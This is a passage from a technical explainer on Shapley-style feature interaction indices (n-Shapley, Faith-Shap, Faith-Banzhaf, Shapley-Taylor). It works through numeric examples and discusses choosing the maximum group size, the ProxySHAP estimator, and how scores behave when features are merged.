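Bordt and von Luxburg keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of the largest size and adjust the scores of smaller groups so that all the scores add up to the output. They call the results n-Shapley values, where n is the largest group size, not the number of features. The 1-Shapley values are the ordinary Shapley values. For 2-Shapley values, each pair keeps its Shapley interaction score, and each feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the scores of all its pairs. This subtracts each pair's score once in total from its two features, so adding the pair scores restores the total.

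In the five-feature model, feature a has a Shapley value of 4, and its only pair with a nonzero score is worth 2, so it gets 4 − 2/2 = 3. Feature b gets 6 − (2 + 20)/2 = −5. Features c, d and e each get 5 − 20/2 = −5. The single features add up to −17 and the pairs to 42, for a total of 25.

Revealing b never lowers this model's output, so by the monotonicity axiom no semivalue would give it a negative score. It gets −5 here because its score is corrected for the pairs. Each member of a t-way group gets 1/t of the dividend as its Shapley share, then loses half of what its t − 1 pairs received. That loss is always half the dividend, so the member's net share is 1/t − 1/2, which is negative for every t above two. In a ten-way AND, each feature scores −0.4 and each pair 1/9.

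The negative scores make more sense as part of an approximation. Suppose we hide a and add up the 2-Shapley scores of the visible features and pairs. With one, two, three and four of b, c, d and e visible, the sums are −5, −3.3, 5 and 20, while the true outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 20. Because the sum includes only single and pair terms, it is quadratic in the number of visible features, and a quadratic that starts at 0 and rises this late dips below zero first.

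Dhamdhere and colleagues cite such negative scores as an argument against the Shapley interaction index. Their example adds 1 for each of three features and D more when all three are visible. They put each feature's corrected score at 1 − D/3, which is negative when D exceeds 3. Their own formula gives 1 − D/6, which is negative when D exceeds 6, and only that value makes the scores add up to the output. The objection still holds, since a user who reads −5 as "b lowers the output" is misled either way.

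For larger sizes, Bordt and von Luxburg weight the corrections with the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. Writing B_k for these numbers, L for the largest size and m for t − s, a group of s features receives this fraction of a t-way dividend:

The weight is (1/(m + 1)) × the sum of C(m + 1, k) B_k, for k from 0 to the smaller of m and L − s.

The Bernoulli numbers are defined so that the full sum, up to k = m, is zero for every m of at least 1. The sum is complete whenever t is at most L, so the smaller group can receive a share only from dividends with t greater than L, where the sum is cut short.

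### Fitting a sum of group terms

Banzhaf and Shapley scores both solve a least-squares problem in which the sum of the visible features' scores approximates the output on every masked input. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) adds to this sum a score for every visible group of features up to a chosen maximum size. Weighting all masked inputs equally gives the Faith-Banzhaf index. Using the Shapley weights, and requiring an exact match when all features or none are masked, gives the Faith-Shap index.

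Their formulas express both in terms of dividends. For a largest size of two, they simplify to these shares of a t-way dividend, for t of two or more:

| | Each pair | Each single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 6/(t(t + 1)) | −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/2^(t−2) | −(t − 2)/2^(t−1) |

For the four-way dividend of 20, Faith-Shap gives each pair 6 and each feature −4. The six indices describe the five-feature model as follows.

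| Index, largest size two | a | b | c, d, e (each) | Pair a, b | Each pair within b, c, d, e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6.7 | 67 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 47 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3.3 | 25 |
| 2-Shapley | 3 | −5 | −5 | 2 | 6.7 | 25 |
| Faith-Shap | 3 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 3 | −5 | −5 | 2 | 5 | 15 |

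Faith-Banzhaf also has a constant term of 3.75, so it predicts 18.75 for the unmasked input, compared with 10.75 for the best additive fit. Allowing pairs raises the share of variance explained from 40% to 73%. The remaining 27% comes from Fourier terms of order three and four.

The axioms that single out the Shapley value don't determine a unique index once pairs also get scores. Shapley-Taylor, 2-Shapley and Faith-Shap are all linear, symmetric and efficient, and give zero to any group with an irrelevant feature. Singling out one index takes a further requirement. Grabisch and Roubens required that the interaction of i and j equal i's value when j is always present minus its value when j is absent. Dhamdhere and colleagues required that no group below the largest size receive any of a larger group's dividend. Tsai and colleagues required that the scores solve a least-squares problem, and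 proved that only Faith-Shap then satisfies the axioms.

*Faith-Shap: The Faithful Shapley Interaction Index* argues that its added axiom is more natural than Shapley-Taylor's, using an example of eleven people working on a task. A person working alone earns nothing. A group of two or more earns 1 per person, minus a loss p for every pair in the group. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 per person and −0.1 per pair that define the group's payoff. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because that is what a person earns alone, and each pair +0.1, even though the payoff includes a loss for every pair. With p = 0.2, the full team earns exactly 0 and all the Shapley-Taylor scores are 0.

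This is a good argument against using Shapley-Taylor at size two for a model with large interactions. It doesn't show that Faith-Shap is right in general, since its −4 for b is no easier to interpret than −5. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) make a related complaint in *High Dimensional Model Explanations* that, for a product of three features worth D, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair D/3 if the largest group size is two and nothing if it is three.

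### Choosing a large enough size

The pair b, c shows how much the answer can depend on the size.

| Largest size | n-Shapley | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 3 | −3.3 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true dividend of b, c is 0. As the largest group size increases, two of the three indices give the pair a large positive score and then a negative one before reaching 0. At size five, the number of features, the list includes every group, so each of the three indices returns the dividends themselves. The same happens at size four because this model has no interaction among more than four features. The Shapley interaction index scores the pair at 6.7 whatever the largest size, because it gives every group a share of the dividend of every larger group that contains it.

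Bordt and von Luxburg prove in general that if a model has no interactions among more than L features, all three efficient indices with maximum group size L recover its group terms exactly and so agree with one another. This requires a masking method, such as the interventional average, that adds no dividends for groups of more than L features.

Below that size, different models can share scores, just as they can share Shapley values. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that Faith-Shap with largest size k gives reliable answers about a class of models only if no model in the class has an interaction among more than k features. Otherwise it spreads the larger interactions over the smaller groups.

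One practical check is to raise the maximum group size and see whether the scores change, because n-Shapley values change only if the model has interactions larger than the starting size. Enouen and Liu also suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the black box, they say, single-feature SHAP scores are generally trustworthy on that data. On a bird-classification task, they found a large gap between the two models. Comparing accuracy seems to me a weaker test than training the additive model to copy the black box's predictions, which they also allow, because two models can be equally accurate without computing the same thing. Even if the copy matches, correlated features can produce interactions under the conditional average, the masking method they use.

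### Estimating group scores for many features

All of this assumes that the dividends are known, and computing them takes 2^n runs of the model. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces the model with a stand-in whose interaction scores are cheap to compute exactly. It has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of masked inputs, picking the number of visible features uniformly and then a random set of that size, and run the model on each.
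2. Train boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from which features are visible.
3. Compute the trees' interaction scores exactly. Each leaf of a tree applies when certain features are visible and certain others are masked, and a condition of that kind has simple dividends. One pass over the leaves gives the score of any group.
4. Optionally, estimate the interaction scores of the errors, meaning the model's outputs minus the trees' predictions, and add them to the trees' scores.

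The last step works because the indices are linear, so the model's scores equal the trees' scores plus the scores of the errors. ProxySPEX also fits trees, but it computes its scores from Fourier coefficients, which can require computation that grows as 4^d for trees of depth d. It also does not correct for the trees' errors.

The sampling in step 1 suits large interactions. All the words of a 20-word AND appear in one of every 21 masks on average, compared with about one in a million when each word is kept with probability one half.

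The correction in step 4 is not always worth making. It reuses every sampled output for every group, and for Shapley interactions among k ≥ 2 features, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of samples. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is far above n^(k−1). In their medium-sized problems, that took more than 10,000 runs. On larger ones, the correction could make the estimates worse.

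They tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-caption pairs, usually explaining 30 inputs from each. They measured the squared error of the scores relative to the squared size of the true scores. ProxySPEX had been the best method for small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, for large ones. ProxySHAP had lower error than both, often by orders of magnitude, and still worked with more than a thousand features.

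For many of the tabular datasets, the model being explained was itself a set of boosted trees, which favours a method that fits boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the advantage held for transformers, graph networks and artificial games too. Computing the true scores by trying every mask is feasible only up to about 25 features, so tests with more features rely on models with a known structure or on indirect measures.

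One of the indirect tests used CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption, on 200 pairs with about 60 to 72 features each. The team estimated Faith-Banzhaf scores at size two with 1,000 to 100,000 runs, added and removed features in order of their scores, and measured how far apart the two output curves were. Without the correction, ProxySHAP gave a better combination of quality and running time than ProxySPEX and the regression method designed for this task. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower without improving the results.

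### A group and its members

An analyst can also treat a group as one feature from the start, for example by scoring a phrase instead of its individual words. Patel and colleagues give the example of "isn't", which one program keeps whole and another splits into "is" and "n't". It would be convenient if the scores of the two pieces added up to the score of the whole word.

Banzhaf scores have this property because merging two members of a t-way group leaves t − 1 members, which doubles each member's share, so the merged feature receives what the two received together. In the five-feature model, b and c score 3.5 and 2.5, and the merged feature scores 6. The property holds only for merging two features at a time. Merging b, c and d gives 11, but their separate scores add up to 8.5. Patel and colleagues extend the property to interactions and use it as one of four axioms, and only the Banzhaf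 interaction index satisfies all four.

Shapley scores lack the property even for two features. Separately, b and c score 6 + 5 = 11, and merged they score 1 + 20/3, or about 7.7. If a t-way dividend has r of its members inside the merged group, those members receive r/t of it when scored separately. Merged, they count as one player among t − r + 1 and receive 1/(t − r + 1). The two fractions are equal if r is 1 or if the whole t-way group lies inside the merged one. The difference therefore comes entirely from dividends with at least two members inside the merged group and at least one outside, for which the separate share is larger. Here that is the dividend of 20, of which b and c receive 10 separately and 6.7 merged. Cutting a phrase into more tokens raises its total Shapley score if its interactions with the rest of the text are positive.

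Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, explain the conflict differently, by defining a new score for the group. A group S receives |S|/t of the dividend of every t-feature group that contains all of S, and nothing from other dividends. The pair b, c gets half of 20, or 10. The members' Shapley values add up to 11, which is 1 more, because they include b's half of the dividend of a, b. They prove that the gap always consists of the members' shares of dividends that involve some of S but not all of it.

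The theorem is correct for the score Zheng and colleagues use, but it doesn't explain why merging features changes Shapley values, which is the problem they start from. Features c, d and e appear only together, so Zheng and colleagues find no conflict when the group gets 15 and each member gets 5. But merging the three into one feature reduces their total to 10, because b then takes half of the dividend instead of a quarter.

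The group score also depends on how one writes the model. In the complaint detector, "terrible" and "awful" each have a dividend of 10, and the pair has a dividend of −10. The pair's group score is therefore −10, although the two words together raise the output by 10. If one writes the same function as a single OR term, the pair scores 10 and the conflict disappears. Zheng and colleagues use OR terms alongside AND terms, but the split between the two is not unique.

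A more useful result is a measure of whether a group is a sensible unit: the fraction of the members' interaction effects, counted by absolute size, that comes from terms containing the whole group. In the five-feature model it is 10/11 for the group b, c and 1/5 for the group a, b. On networks trained to reproduce functions with known interactions, it averaged 0.95 for groups that always act together, 0.59 for groups that sometimes do and 0.01 for groups that never do. For BERT-large, a language model fine-tuned to judge sentiment, the measure was 0.74 for "mesmerizing performances" in a film review and 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which cuts the name "Blair Witch" in half. These phrases were picked as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often the measure agrees with human readers.
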